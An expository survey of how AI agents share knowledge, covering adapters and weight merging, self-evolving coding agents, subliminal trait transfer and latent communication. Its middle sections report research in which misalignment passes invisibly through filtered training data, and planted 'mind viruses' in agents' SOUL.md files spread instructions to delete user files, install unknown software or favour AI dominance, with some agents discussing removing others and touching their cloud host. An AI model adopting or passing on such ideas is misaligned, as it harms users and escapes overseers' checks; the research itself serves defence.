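*Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2023) tries a lighter method than masks, which can change the behavior of a whole network. It poses a challenge called SKILL, in which many agents learn different tasks in different places and then share what they have learned until every agent can do every task. The tasks are 102 image-classification problems, such as naming flowers or types of room, with 5,033 categories and about two million training images in total.

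Every agent has the same frozen image network, which turns a picture into a list of 2,048 numbers. For each task, an agent trains a final layer that maps this list to the task's categories. It can also train one adjustable constant for each of the network's roughly 22,000 neurons. For the first task, which has 102 kinds of flower, the layer and constants total about 231,000 numbers, or 1% of the 22.9 million in the frozen network. The agent sends this module to all the others with a short statistical description of its training images. Each recipient stores both alongside the modules it already has. To classify a picture, an agent compares it with the stored descriptions, guesses which task it belongs to and loads that task's module.

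One module can't overwrite another, so new tasks cause errors only when the agent misidentifies the task. After all 102 tasks, the better of two methods for identifying the task was correct 87.1% of the time. Accuracy on the flower task stayed within 90% of its original level. With several older methods for learning tasks in sequence, it fell to nearly zero after ten more tasks, even though Ge and colleagues supplied those methods with the correct task for each picture. According to USC Viterbi, the engineering school where the team worked, having 102 agents each learn one task and then share what they learned cut the learning time by a factor of 101.5, including the time spent communicating.

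The work parallelizes almost perfectly because the modules hardly interact. The flower module gives the same answer whether the agent has one other module or a hundred. Ge and colleagues found promising signs that earlier tasks can speed up later ones, but the factor of 101.5 does not depend on that effect. The finished agent knows more than any agent did at the start because it has 102 modules instead of one.

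### Adapters and merged language models

For large language models, the closest equivalent of a SKILL module is an adapter. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix $W$ untouched and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, the adapter for that matrix contains about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% as many. An agent that has learned to handle refunds could send its adapter as a small file to every agent that runs the same model.

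Agents can keep received adapters separate and load the one they need, or merge them into one model. Merging starts from the changes that training made to the common weights $w_0$:

$$w = w_0 + \lambda_1 (w_1 - w_0) + \lambda_2 (w_2 - w_0)$$

Setting both $\lambda$ values to one half gives the plain average, which also halves each change. Larger values keep more of both skills but worsen any clash between them. With adapters, software must add the products $BA$ rather than average $B$ and $A$ separately. In the one-number case, an adapter with $B = 2$ and $A = 1$ adds 2 to the weight, and so does one with $B = -2$ and $A = -1$. Averaging the two $B$ values gives zero, as does averaging the two $A$ values, so the merged adapter changes nothing. As with the swapped units, the problem is that two different sets of numbers can produce the same behavior.

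Soltoggio and colleagues list adapters among the components that agents running the same language model could exchange. Nath and colleagues propose adapters as the way to extend MOSAIC to language models, and cite earlier work such as LoraHub (2024), which combines LoRA modules to handle new tasks. Their experiments used small networks on grid and image tasks, so the gains they measured can't be carried over to groups of language-model agents, which start with broad abilities and may have less to gain from each other's help on an easy task. Nath and colleagues also warn that requiring a common foundation model could leave fewer agents able to share.

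### A collective of lifelong learners

L2D2-C and SKILL belong to a larger research program, shared-experience lifelong learning, which the US defense research agency DARPA funded. In their 2024 article, Soltoggio and colleagues, who include researchers from both projects, imagine that this research could lead to a very large number of independent units on devices such as robots, satellites and medical equipment. The units would keep learning throughout their lives and exchange what they learn without a central authority. For instance, one device might discover how to block a new cyberattack and send the defense to all the others before the attack reaches them.

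Each unit would need to add new knowledge without losing the old, reuse what it or others know, request or send particular pieces of knowledge, and decide for itself when to do so. It could send raw examples, which suit agents with different models but use a lot of bandwidth and can expose private data. Weights are more compact but usually work only in a matching model. Where models differ, one can also train on the outputs of another, a slow method that Hinton calls education.

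The article assumes that agents share knowledge honestly and that each tries to improve its own performance without undermining the others. It also assumes that the tasks have something in common, because reusing knowledge would not help if they were all unrelated. The agents also need a common language or protocol, which does not yet exist for learned knowledge in general. Soltoggio and colleagues expect a group's advantage over one agent to decline once the group has learned all the available tasks, as it did in L2D2-C. A lasting advantage would therefore depend on a steady supply of new tasks.

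They warn that a harmful skill could spread through the group before any person intervenes. Deleting the agents that first learned it might not remove it, since others would already have built it into their weights. It may also be unclear who is responsible when no central body runs the system. They suggest that agents accept knowledge only from a trusted group, or test it before use. A test can show whether a new module does its job, but it may reveal little about what else the module does. A model that trains on another's output can also pick up hidden traits.

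Soltoggio and colleagues consider decentralization a safeguard, because many independent agents with different goals would offset the power of a few large models. The methods that work best so far are in tension with this hope. SKILL agents become identical once they have shared everything, and both SKILL and L2D2-C require every agent to have the same backbone, so a fault in that backbone would affect the whole group. Keeping the agents diverse would mean limiting what they share.

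Knowledge is also harder to trace in weights than in notes. MOSAIC's mixing proportions show which agents' masks influenced a given agent, which Nath and colleagues consider a gain in interpretability. The proportions show where a skill came from and how strongly it counts, but they don't show what the skill does. The software also merges the earlier masks into one before each new exchange, so the sources are lost unless someone has logged them.

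### Group-Evolving Agents: sharing the record of improvement

Agents don't need matching weights to share training histories. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) used such histories to improve coding agents. The language models inside the agents stay fixed, but the harness changes, including each agent's tools, its instructions and the order in which it works. Because the harness is code, a coding agent can rewrite its own.

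The system, GEA, keeps an archive of all working agents and selects two parents for each round. It ranks agents by

$$\text{score}(i) = \alpha_i \sqrt{\text{nov}(i)}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of test tasks that agent $i$ solves. Its novelty, $\text{nov}(i)$, measures how much the set of tasks it solves differs from those of its four most similar neighbors in the archive. An agent that solves 60% of the tasks with a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.12. One that solves 50% with a novelty of 0.09 scores 0.15 and ranks higher, because it may have found something that the others lack.

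Each parent contributes four records to a common pool:

- the changes made so far to its own code
- its attempted solution to a randomly chosen task that it failed
- the full log of that attempt, including every tool it used
- the result of the evaluation, which shows how the attempt failed

In the reflection step, OpenAI's o1 model reads the whole pool for each parent and writes directions for improving that parent's tools, workflow or instructions. Another model, at first Claude Haiku 4.5 and later the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, turns the directions into changes to the parent's code. The system then tests the two new agents and adds them to the archive if they run and can do basic coding. For example, one parent may have built a tool that extracts short pieces of a long file, while the other keeps failing because it reads whole files. The pool contains both facts, so the reflection step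 can recommend the tool to the second parent.

For comparison, Weng and colleagues ran a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier self-improving system. That system creates one new agent at a time from a single parent, and its reflection step uses only that parent's history. They ran it for 60 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and ran GEA for 30, so each system produced 60 agents. Both systems switched from the weaker to the stronger Claude model at the same stage.

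| Result | Shared histories (GEA) | Isolated histories |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best agent | 71.0% | 56.7% |
| Polyglot (coding in several languages), best agent | 88.3% | 68.3% |
| Key tools in the best agent, out of nine | 8 | 5 |
| Earlier agents that contributed to the best one | 17 | 9 |
| Average rounds needed to repair an inserted bug | 1.4 | 5.0 |

The row on tools best explains the difference in scores. In the isolated system, agents on separate branches discovered four tools that the best agent lacked and had no way to get. In GEA, five of the best agent's tools came from different parents. The count of earlier contributors is weaker evidence, because a GEA agent inherits from two parents in every round and therefore collects ancestors faster by design. The repair test also favored GEA, because it paired the broken agent with a working one from its own group, which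 the reflection step could learn from.

The headline score warrants more caution because others have since judged SWE-bench Verified to be flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. These faults affect both systems, which used the same models, so they make the absolute scores unreliable but don't explain the gap between them.

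The scores are also harder to compare because the two systems' best agents apparently faced different numbers of problems, unless the scores are averages over several runs. The full benchmark has 500 problems, but agents first had to pass smaller sets of 10 and 50. A score of 56.7% matches 34 problems out of 60 and no whole number out of 500, while 71.0% matches 355 out of 500 and no whole number out of 60. Polyglot gives a cleaner comparison, since the scores there match 53 and 41 problems out of 60, and Weng and colleagues kept most of the test problems out of the evolution process. The difference of 12 problems is substantial, but the test is small.

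GEA also roughly matched the 71.8% scored by the best human-designed agent on SWE-bench Verified and far exceeded the 52.0% scored by the best one on Polyglot. Those agents ran GPT-5, so the comparison reflects the quality of both the harness and the model. The evolved harness also beat the original when the experimenters replaced the coding model with others from OpenAI and Anthropic, which is a more informative result. Other models could use what GEA had learned because it was in the tools and workflow.

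The comparison with the isolated system is fairer than most, since both systems produced 60 agents and a complete run of either cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench Verified. It shows that, for similar money, agents that learn from each other's histories can improve faster than agents that learn only from their own. It doesn't show that a group beats a single agent with the same budget, because the isolated system also produced many agents. The finished product is a single agent that no longer needs the group.

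A person can read everything that passes between these agents, because it consists of code, logs and written directions, but it is less certain that anyone would. By the time GEA reached its best score on SWE-bench Verified, it had added 9,663 lines of code. Weng and colleagues warn that such changes may lack a clear structure and build up into systems that are hard to understand fully.

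## Unintended spread of traits and ideas between agents

Developers decide what their agents will share when they average weights or set up a shared store, but agents can also pass on things that nobody meant them to share. In what researchers call subliminal learning, a model that trains on another model's output can pick up a preference or a harmful tendency that the output never mentions. Ideas can also spread without training, when an agent adopts one from a message, saves it to a file it reads every session, and repeats it to the next agent.

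### Owls in lists of numbers

Companies often train a new model to imitate an older one, which is called distillation, and filter out the examples they don't want. The web shop might train a new refund agent on the old agent's logs after deleting every log that shows bad behavior. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a filter is enough. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026.

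In the main experiment, the teacher and the student were copies of the same OpenAI model. Cloud and colleagues told the teacher to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers such as 285, 574, 384. They kept only answers in a strict number format, so the lists contained no words. They then fine-tuned the student on these lists, without the instruction about owls, and asked it about its favorite animal in many different ways.

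The researchers repeated the experiment with other animals and with trees. The student named the teacher's favorite more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the Nature paper. A student whose teacher had no favorite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. This control matters because fine-tuning on any list of numbers might change how a model answers questions about animals.

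Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. One teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. Its student became misaligned too, even though Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. In a more realistic test, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on math problems, and they kept only correct solutions whose reasoning looked harmless. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

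Cloud and colleagues could not reliably find the hidden traits in the data by reading many examples themselves, asking language models to classify the data, or giving a model examples in its context to see whether it could pick up the pattern. The signal also seems to be specific to a model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. Averaging weights depends on a common starting point for a similar reason.

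This limit may not hold for ordinary text. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports, with some caveats, that normal-looking text can transfer positive attitudes toward subjects such as New York City or Ronald Reagan from one model family to another. Ordinary text can convey an attitude through word choice in many ways, so this may be a different effect from the one in the number lists.

### What one small training step does

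Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain their results. If a student and a teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small gradient step on the teacher's output moves the student toward the teacher, whatever inputs the student trains on.

Let $w_0$ be the shared starting weights, and suppose that training has moved the teacher a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction $d$, to $w_0 + \varepsilon d$. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix that shows how much each output for input $x$ changes when each weight changes slightly. On input $x$, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $\varepsilon J(x)d$. If the student takes a gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

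$$\Delta w \approx \eta\,\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J(x)^\top J(x)\right] d$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the training inputs. To see how far this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by $d$:

$$d \cdot \Delta w \approx \eta\,\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\lVert J(x)d \rVert^2\right] \ge 0$$

An average of squares can't be negative, so to this approximation the student never moves against the teacher's direction. It moves along that direction unless the teacher's change left the teacher's output the same on every training input.

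In a simple example, a model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, which both start at zero. On number prompts it outputs $u + v$, and its score for owls is $u$. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its $u$ to 0.1, which also raises its output on number prompts to 0.1. The student starts with both weights at zero and trains to match that output. Both weights contribute equally to the output, so a gradient step of size 0.5 raises each to 0.05. The student's number output then matches the teacher's, and its owl score has risen from 0 to 0.05 without any training examples about owls.

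A student that starts with different weights can move in the opposite direction. If it starts with $u = 0.3$ and $v = -0.1$, it outputs 0.2 on number prompts. Training on the same data lowers both weights by 0.05, so its owl score falls from 0.3 to 0.25.

The theorem doesn't fully cover the language-model experiments, because fine-tuning takes many steps and the student is trained on tokens sampled from the teacher instead of the teacher's full numerical output. In the owl experiment, the teacher's preference also came from a prompt, so its weights had not changed. The theorem doesn't predict the size of the effect either. In the two-weight example, the student could have matched the teacher equally well by raising $v$ to 0.1 and leaving its owl score at zero. Experiments are needed to determine which kind of solution a real model finds.

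Cloud and colleagues did find the effect in a small image classifier, a simpler setting. The student learned to recognize handwritten digits from a teacher, although its training included no images of digits and none of the outputs that stand for digits.

### Is the effect an artifact of LoRA?

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) argues that subliminal learning comes from the way researchers had fine-tuned their models. Cloud and colleagues had fine-tuned open-weight models using LoRA adapters of rank 8, where rank is the width of the adapter's two thin matrices. Nief and colleagues varied the rank on one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, with 10,000 number lists per dataset, and measured how often the student named the teacher's favorite animal.

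| Favorite animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 71.9% | 6.5% |

The effect was generally strongest at a middle rank, which differed between animals, and it disappeared when all the weights were fine-tuned. It did not appear for dolphins at any rank, and another model, Llama 3.1, showed almost no effect for any of the three animals tried.

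The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. With Qwen's default prompt in both training and testing, the student trained for cats named cats 39.0% of the time. With no system prompt in the test, it did so only 2.6% of the time. Nief and colleagues then switched the adapter on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in the default prompt, and this restored most of the effect. The student had apparently tied the preference to a word that was present throughout its training.

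*Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, reports the effect at every LoRA rank and with full fine-tuning, given enough data and the right learning rate (the size of each training step). Nief and colleagues list only one learning rate for their experiments, so a rank that seemed to block the effect may have needed a different one.

The Nature paper appeared before the dispute over LoRA's role, but some of its evidence is relevant. Its theorem is about gradient descent on a network's weights and does not involve LoRA, and its image classifier had no adapters. LoRA alone is therefore unlikely to cause the effect, though neither result shows how strong the effect is in a fully fine-tuned language model. The experiments with code and math reasoning show that the effect isn't limited to numbers, but they don't settle whether it depends on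 LoRA. OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes models, so Nief and colleagues could not examine the GPT models, in which the effect had been most consistent.

The claim in Nief and colleagues' title therefore looks too strong, but their evidence that the effect is fragile still holds. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* likewise finds that changing any one of many variables can remove the effect. Nief and colleagues cite *Subliminal Steering* (2026), which used a steering vector (a trained list of numbers that shifts a model's hidden states) to transfer traits more consistently.

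Subliminal trait transfer is fragile, which makes it hard to exploit but also hard to rule out. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* notes that nobody can yet reliably predict which traits a given training run will transfer, and that an early countermeasure works only if the developer already knows the trait. In a 2025 study that Nief and colleagues discuss, Schrodi and colleagues removed the effect by leaving out of the student's training the tokens at which teachers with different preferences would make different choices.

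Favorite animals are also simple traits, and Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues call for research on more complex ones. But agents that are copies of one model already meet the main condition for the effect. If a developer trains them on each other's logs, it makes sense to record which model produced each log as well as check its contents. The Nature paper recommends that safety evaluations examine where models and their training data come from.

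### Ideas that agents write into their own instructions

An idea can also spread without any change to a model's weights. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) studies ideas or goals that lead the agents who adopt them to pass them on. These mind viruses travel through ordinary messages and spread only if the receiving agent goes along with them. The research team includes researchers at Anthropic.

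One of their experiments was a chain of brief meetings. Each agent had its own computer. After each work session, the software erased the agent's context but kept its files. One file, SOUL.md, describes the agent's character and goals, and the surrounding program inserts it into the system prompt whenever the agent starts. OpenClaw agents have the same file.

The researchers wrote an idea into the first agent's SOUL.md and connected that agent to a second one, which had not seen the idea. The two could exchange messages for ten turns. If the second agent copied the idea into its own SOUL.md, it started its next session with the idea in its instructions but no memory of the conversation. The researchers then connected the second agent to a third, and so on.

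They tested four ideas that called for a specific action. The mildest was to create a text file promoting a cryptocurrency, and others were to delete a user's files or install unknown software. The first agent passed the idea on in 61% of its conversations. Later agents with the idea in SOUL.md did so in 55%, and the rate stayed roughly constant along the chain. About 12% of the agents that adopted the idea saved it in another file instead, and they passed it on in only 17% of their conversations. In 68%, the transfer failed on their side, often because they never brought the idea up. An idea therefore spreads much better from a file that the program loads automatically than from one that the agent has to open.

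General beliefs were harder to preserve, because agents restated them in their own words and mixed them with the instructions they already had. In one chain, a belief in American dominance became a remark about the kind of computer system the agents ran on. Agents kept passing on the altered version, so a supervisor who searched for the original claim would have missed it.

In a second experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one of them started with an idea, which it could spread only through direct messages. Agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted a concern for whales and started planning software to translate whale calls. A belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or a Qwen model, but not among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some of the Gemini agents dropped their tasks and discussed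 converting or removing the others. The most serious action, a command sent to the cloud service that hosted them, occurred in one of 20 trials. Far fewer agents adopted the idea when the first agent could contact only one other, which then had to pass it to the rest.

### When spread grows

Whether an idea spreads through a large population depends on how many others each carrier passes it to. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number. In its simplest form it is

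$$R = c \times p$$

where $c$ is the number of new agents that each carrier meets and $p$ is the chance that a meeting passes the idea on. If each carrier meets five new agents and the chance is 0.3, then $R = 5 \times 0.3 = 1.5$. One carrier leads on average to 1.5 new ones, they lead to 2.25, and the tenth round adds about 58. If the chance is only 0.15, $R$ is 0.75. Each round is then smaller than the one before, and a single carrier leads on average to three more in total before the idea dies out.

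The idea spreads when $R$ is above one, meaning when each carrier meets more than $1/p$ new agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues give the same rule. In their chains, later carriers passed the idea on in about half of their conversations, averaging the 55% and 17% rates weighted by how common each case was. At that rate, an idea would keep spreading if each carrier met more than two new agents.

An agent's files can last for a long time, so the number of agents it meets while carrying an idea depends partly on how soon someone cleans those files. Suppose a carrier meets one new agent a day and has a 0.1 chance of passing the idea on at each meeting. If its file stays unchanged for 30 days, $R$ is 3. If the owner restores a clean copy after five days, $R$ is 0.5.

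The idea also spreads more slowly as fewer agents remain that can adopt it. If $R$ starts at 1.5, it falls below one once more than a third of the agents, distributed evenly through the population, already carry the idea or resist it. A developer could therefore stop growth without protecting every agent.

The simple formula treats all agents as equally connected, but in real networks some agents have more connections than others. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) tracked false statements in a network that agents had formed themselves. Statements from well-connected agents spread faster and reached more of the group, while those from agents at the edge of the network often did not spread. Protecting the best-connected agents first would probably reduce spread more than protecting the same number chosen at random.

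### Tasks, distrust and warnings

The 55% rate comes from conditions that favored spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues used an automated search to find versions of each idea that spread well, and ran most tests on two fairly susceptible models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The agents also had little else to do. The researchers varied these conditions to see what would slow an idea down.

Giving agents coding tasks reduced spread, mainly because agents carrying the idea often forgot to mention it when they found unfinished work in their files. Agents with an empty SOUL.md were more likely to adopt an idea than agents with OpenClaw's default text. But a detailed personality didn't prevent adoption. One agent with a pirate persona accepted the idea and stayed in character throughout.

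Distrust of the source also limited the spread of ideas. When the opening prompt presented the conversation as part of a social network for agents, the agents questioned the messages more and adopted ideas much less often. The team also built a local copy of the agent forum Moltbook. They found no version of an idea that spread through posts alone, partly because other posts diluted the message. They got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only when an ordinary computer virus did some of the copying.

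An explicit warning had the largest effect. The researchers added a paragraph to SOUL.md that described self-spreading ideas and told the agent not to comply with any request to do something and pass it on. The four ideas stopped spreading completely. The researchers then used the search to test more than 150 new versions on Claude Haiku 4.5 agents with the warning, and none spread past the first agent that received it. Some warned agents even persuaded the carrier to remove the idea from its own file.

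Susceptibility also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the ideas even when its own SOUL.md already contained them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was highly resistant. But general ability didn't guarantee resistance, since GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action ideas as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

These results do not show that a warning would stop every such idea. It probably worked so well because every successful version contained a clear instruction to pass the idea on, and agents had been warned to look for such instructions. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their search was unlikely to find subtler versions, and that someone with more advanced techniques might get around the warning. They also planted every idea themselves, so it is unclear how often self-spreading ideas arise on their own. A whole group can come to share a false belief, though, as happened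 on the July 2026 message board.

So far, there is little sign of such spread in public. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched about 700,000 Moltbook posts made before mid-March 2026, after removing a large spam campaign, and found roughly 2,000 that tried to start something similar. In almost every case, a few accounts had written most of the related posts, and the activity ended soon after they stopped. A joke religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer, but people who found it amusing may have caused some of its spread. The researchers conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited threat. They expect the risk to grow if companies run large networks in which outsiders can reach the most trusted agents only through other agents.

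### Influence that the messages don't show

Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) found in *Thought Virus* that a hidden bias can spread through conversation without any training. A warning about suspicious requests can't help in this case, because there is no request to notice. The conference listing describes networks of six agents, connected in two different ways. One agent's prompt contained text that made the model favor a concept, even though the text was unrelated to it in meaning. The bias weakened as it passed from agent to agent but remained detectable throughout the network.

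Ordinary opinions can also spread between agents while leaving few traces. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) studied chains in which each agent passes its conclusion to the next. The experimenters showed some agents a small, coordinated set of real comments from the social network Threads. Reading the comments shifted an agent's judgment, and a mirrored set shifted it the other way. Later agents' judgments also shifted, although the messages between agents almost never repeated the comments' claims.

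Searching those messages for the claims would therefore have turned up very little. Controlling which agents saw the comments was more useful. When the experimenters kept the comments out of the later agents' context, the shift shrank by 54% over two handoffs, but the rest still passed through the agents' own conclusions.

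## Communication through internal states instead of text

When one agent writes to another, the sender turns its computation into tokens, one at a time, and the receiver turns the tokens back into hidden states. In latent communication, agents skip both conversions and pass embeddings, hidden states or KV caches directly. Researchers hope this saves time and preserves information that text leaves out.

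### What a model discards when it writes a token

To choose its next token, a model takes the hidden state $h$ from its last layer, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \text{softmax}(h\,W_{\text{out}})$$

The model then emits a single token. Suppose the web shop's agent is naming the cause of a fault and gives "bank" a probability of 0.55 and "browser" 0.40. It writes "bank", and a second agent that reads the word cannot tell whether the first was 55% or 99% sure. The first agent could write out its doubts, but that takes more tokens, and it may not do so.

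Estimates of how much information is lost when agents communicate in text usually compare the capacity of a token with that of a hidden state. A token from a vocabulary of $|\mathcal{V}|$ entries can carry at most $\log_2 |\mathcal{V}|$ bits, about 15 bits for 32,000 entries and 17 for 128,000. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each takes up 131,072 bits, several thousand times as much. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of latent communication, gives a lower figure of more than 40,000 bits for a hidden state of this size.

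These figures measure how much a message could hold, not how much of it is useful, since 4,096 random numbers would take up just as many bits. A hidden state is also computed from the context, so a receiver with the same weights and context could compute it itself and would gain no information from receiving it. A text message can also be a thousand tokens long.

The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as a distinct hidden state. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) assume that models represent concepts as directions in the hidden state, and calculate that one hidden state of Qwen3-8B can hold as much information as about 377 tokens. This matches a count in which each of the 4,096 numbers can take only three values, which gives about 6,500 bits, a twentieth of the first estimate. Only experiments can measure how much of this information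 would help a receiver with its task.

### CIPHER and averaged embeddings

An early method kept the model's uncertainty by changing what it emits. Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, replaced each token with an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by probability:

$$\bar{e}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{V}|} p_{t,i}\, e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $p_{t,i}$ is its probability at step $t$. In one of their examples, a model wrote "9" where the correct digit was "6". If the embeddings of "6" and "9" were (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model gave them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, text would pass on (0, 1) and their method, CIPHER, would pass on (0.4, 0.6). The receiver would still have some trace of the "6".

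Pham and colleagues tested CIPHER in debates, where two models answer a question, see each other's answers and revise their own. Two copies of LLaMA2-70B, set to different temperatures, debated for three rounds. Temperature controls how evenly a model spreads its probability over tokens. On arithmetic problems, a single answer was correct 79.5% of the time, compared with 81.1% for a text debate and 85.0% for a CIPHER debate. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, CIPHER scored 66.0% and text debate 64.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs of the text debate. Each test had only 200 questions.

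Another experiment supports the explanation that the gain came from alternatives that text omits. Accuracy stayed close to that of full CIPHER when the models averaged embeddings only at steps where they were uncertain, but dropped sharply when they averaged only at steps where they were confident.

People can roughly read a CIPHER message by finding the token nearest to each average. In the example above, the nearest token is "9", so this translation drops the "6" again. The two models need a common vocabulary, although their embeddings can differ. To send a message from LLaMA-65B to LLaMA2-70B, the software combined the sender's probabilities with the receiver's embeddings.

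### Interlat and hidden states

An averaged embedding reflects only the choice of the next token. The hidden state behind it may also hold intermediate results that the model has not yet expressed in text. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Interlat, a system that sends these hidden states between agents. One agent produces a plan, and Interlat collects the last-layer hidden state from just before each token. It passes these states through a small trained network, the adapter, and inserts the result into the receiving agent's input in place of token embeddings.

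The receiver has to learn to use this input, so training rewards it for correct actions and for making different predictions when the hidden states come from a different task. A third part of the objective keeps its predictions close to those it would make after reading the plan as text. Early in training, the software replaces part of each message with ordinary token embeddings, because learning from hidden states alone was unstable. Without the adapter, the receiver completed only about 4% of its tasks.

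On the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, a Qwen2.5-7B receiver using Interlat completed 70.5% of tasks of a kind seen in training and 65.4% of unseen ones. The same model fine-tuned on written plans completed 67.1% and 64.9%, so Interlat's advantage nearly disappeared on unseen tasks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Interlat scored 36.9%, while a model trained on written reasoning scored 38.4%. Interlat was slightly ahead on the hardest problems, with 15.8% against 15.1%.

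Du and colleagues also trained a model to produce much shorter messages. The model feeds each hidden state back into itself as the next input instead of writing the plan as text. Eight steps took 0.20 seconds, compared with 9.19 seconds for a full message. The receiver then completed 66.4% of seen tasks and 60.5% of unseen ones. With no message, it completed 62.1% of seen tasks and 62.2% of unseen ones, so the shortest messages did not help on unseen tasks. Du and colleagues describe their work as a feasibility study.

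### LatentMAS from latent thought to final answer

A hidden state from the last layer summarizes what the sender has computed up to one position. A KV cache covers every position at every layer, so a receiver can attend to any part of what the sender processed. Zou and colleagues' LatentMAS combines KV caches with reasoning in hidden states. In its sequential form, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work on a question in turn. All four run the same model with different instructions, and the system needs no training.

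1. The planner reads the question and its instructions and computes a last-layer hidden state $h$. The software does not turn $h$ into a token.

2. The software converts $h$ into something the model can take as input. The model expects embeddings there, and hidden states have different statistical patterns, so the software multiplies $h$ by a matrix:

$$e = h\,W_a, \qquad W_a \approx W_{\text{out}}^{\dagger} W_{\text{in}}$$

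Here $W_{\text{in}}$ holds the vectors that represent input tokens, $W_{\text{out}}$ holds the vectors the model uses to score possible output tokens, and $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. $W_a$ is the matrix that best maps each token's output vector to its input vector. The software computes it once from the existing weights.

3. The planner processes $e$ as if it were the next token, computes a new hidden state and repeats the procedure for $m$ steps. Zou and colleagues call the results latent thoughts. Accuracy was highest at around 40 to 80 steps and then leveled off or fell.

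4. The software copies the planner's keys and values from every layer, for the $t$ positions of its prompt and the $m$ latent steps, and places them in front of the critic's own. In layer $l$ the critic then has the keys

$$K^{(l)} = \left[K^{(l)}_{\text{planner}};\; K^{(l)}_{\text{critic}}\right]$$

and the values in the same arrangement. When the critic computes attention, it compares its queries with the planner's keys as well as its own, much as if it had processed the planner's work itself.

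5. The critic carries out its own latent steps and passes the enlarged cache to the refiner, which does the same for the solver. Only the solver writes text.

Zou and colleagues call the transfer lossless and prove that a receiver produces the same output from the cache as it would from the sender's latent thoughts directly. Copying the cache therefore loses nothing, but separate tests are needed to show whether the receiver uses everything in it.

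### How LatentMAS performed

Zou and colleagues compared LatentMAS with a single model and with a team that had the same roles but exchanged text. They used Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and two Llama 3 models. The table gives some sequential results for Qwen3-8B, in the order single model / text team / LatentMAS.

| Test | Accuracy (%) | Output tokens | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
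| GSM8K (school math) | 81.1 / 92.3 / 93.8 | 1,280 / 2,324 / 860 | 449 / 1,739 / 543 |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 53.0 / 75.0 / 75.3 | 2,098 / 4,260 / 1,555 | 476 / 1,923 / 928 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 64.8 / 69.5 / 74.6 | 2,053 / 3,695 / 1,164 | 1,064 / 3,628 / 1,275 |
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 50.0 / 53.3 / 56.7 | 12,891 / 38,596 / 8,953 | 421 / 2,808 / 688 |

Zou and colleagues report that, across nine tests and the Qwen3 models, LatentMAS improved accuracy by an average of 14.6% over the single model but only 2.8% over the text team. These are relative gains, which for Qwen3-8B amount to about 8.5 and 1.3 percentage points. The text team therefore already achieved most of the improvement, and on some tests it matched or slightly beat LatentMAS. The gain on AIME 2024 was one more correct answer out of 30.

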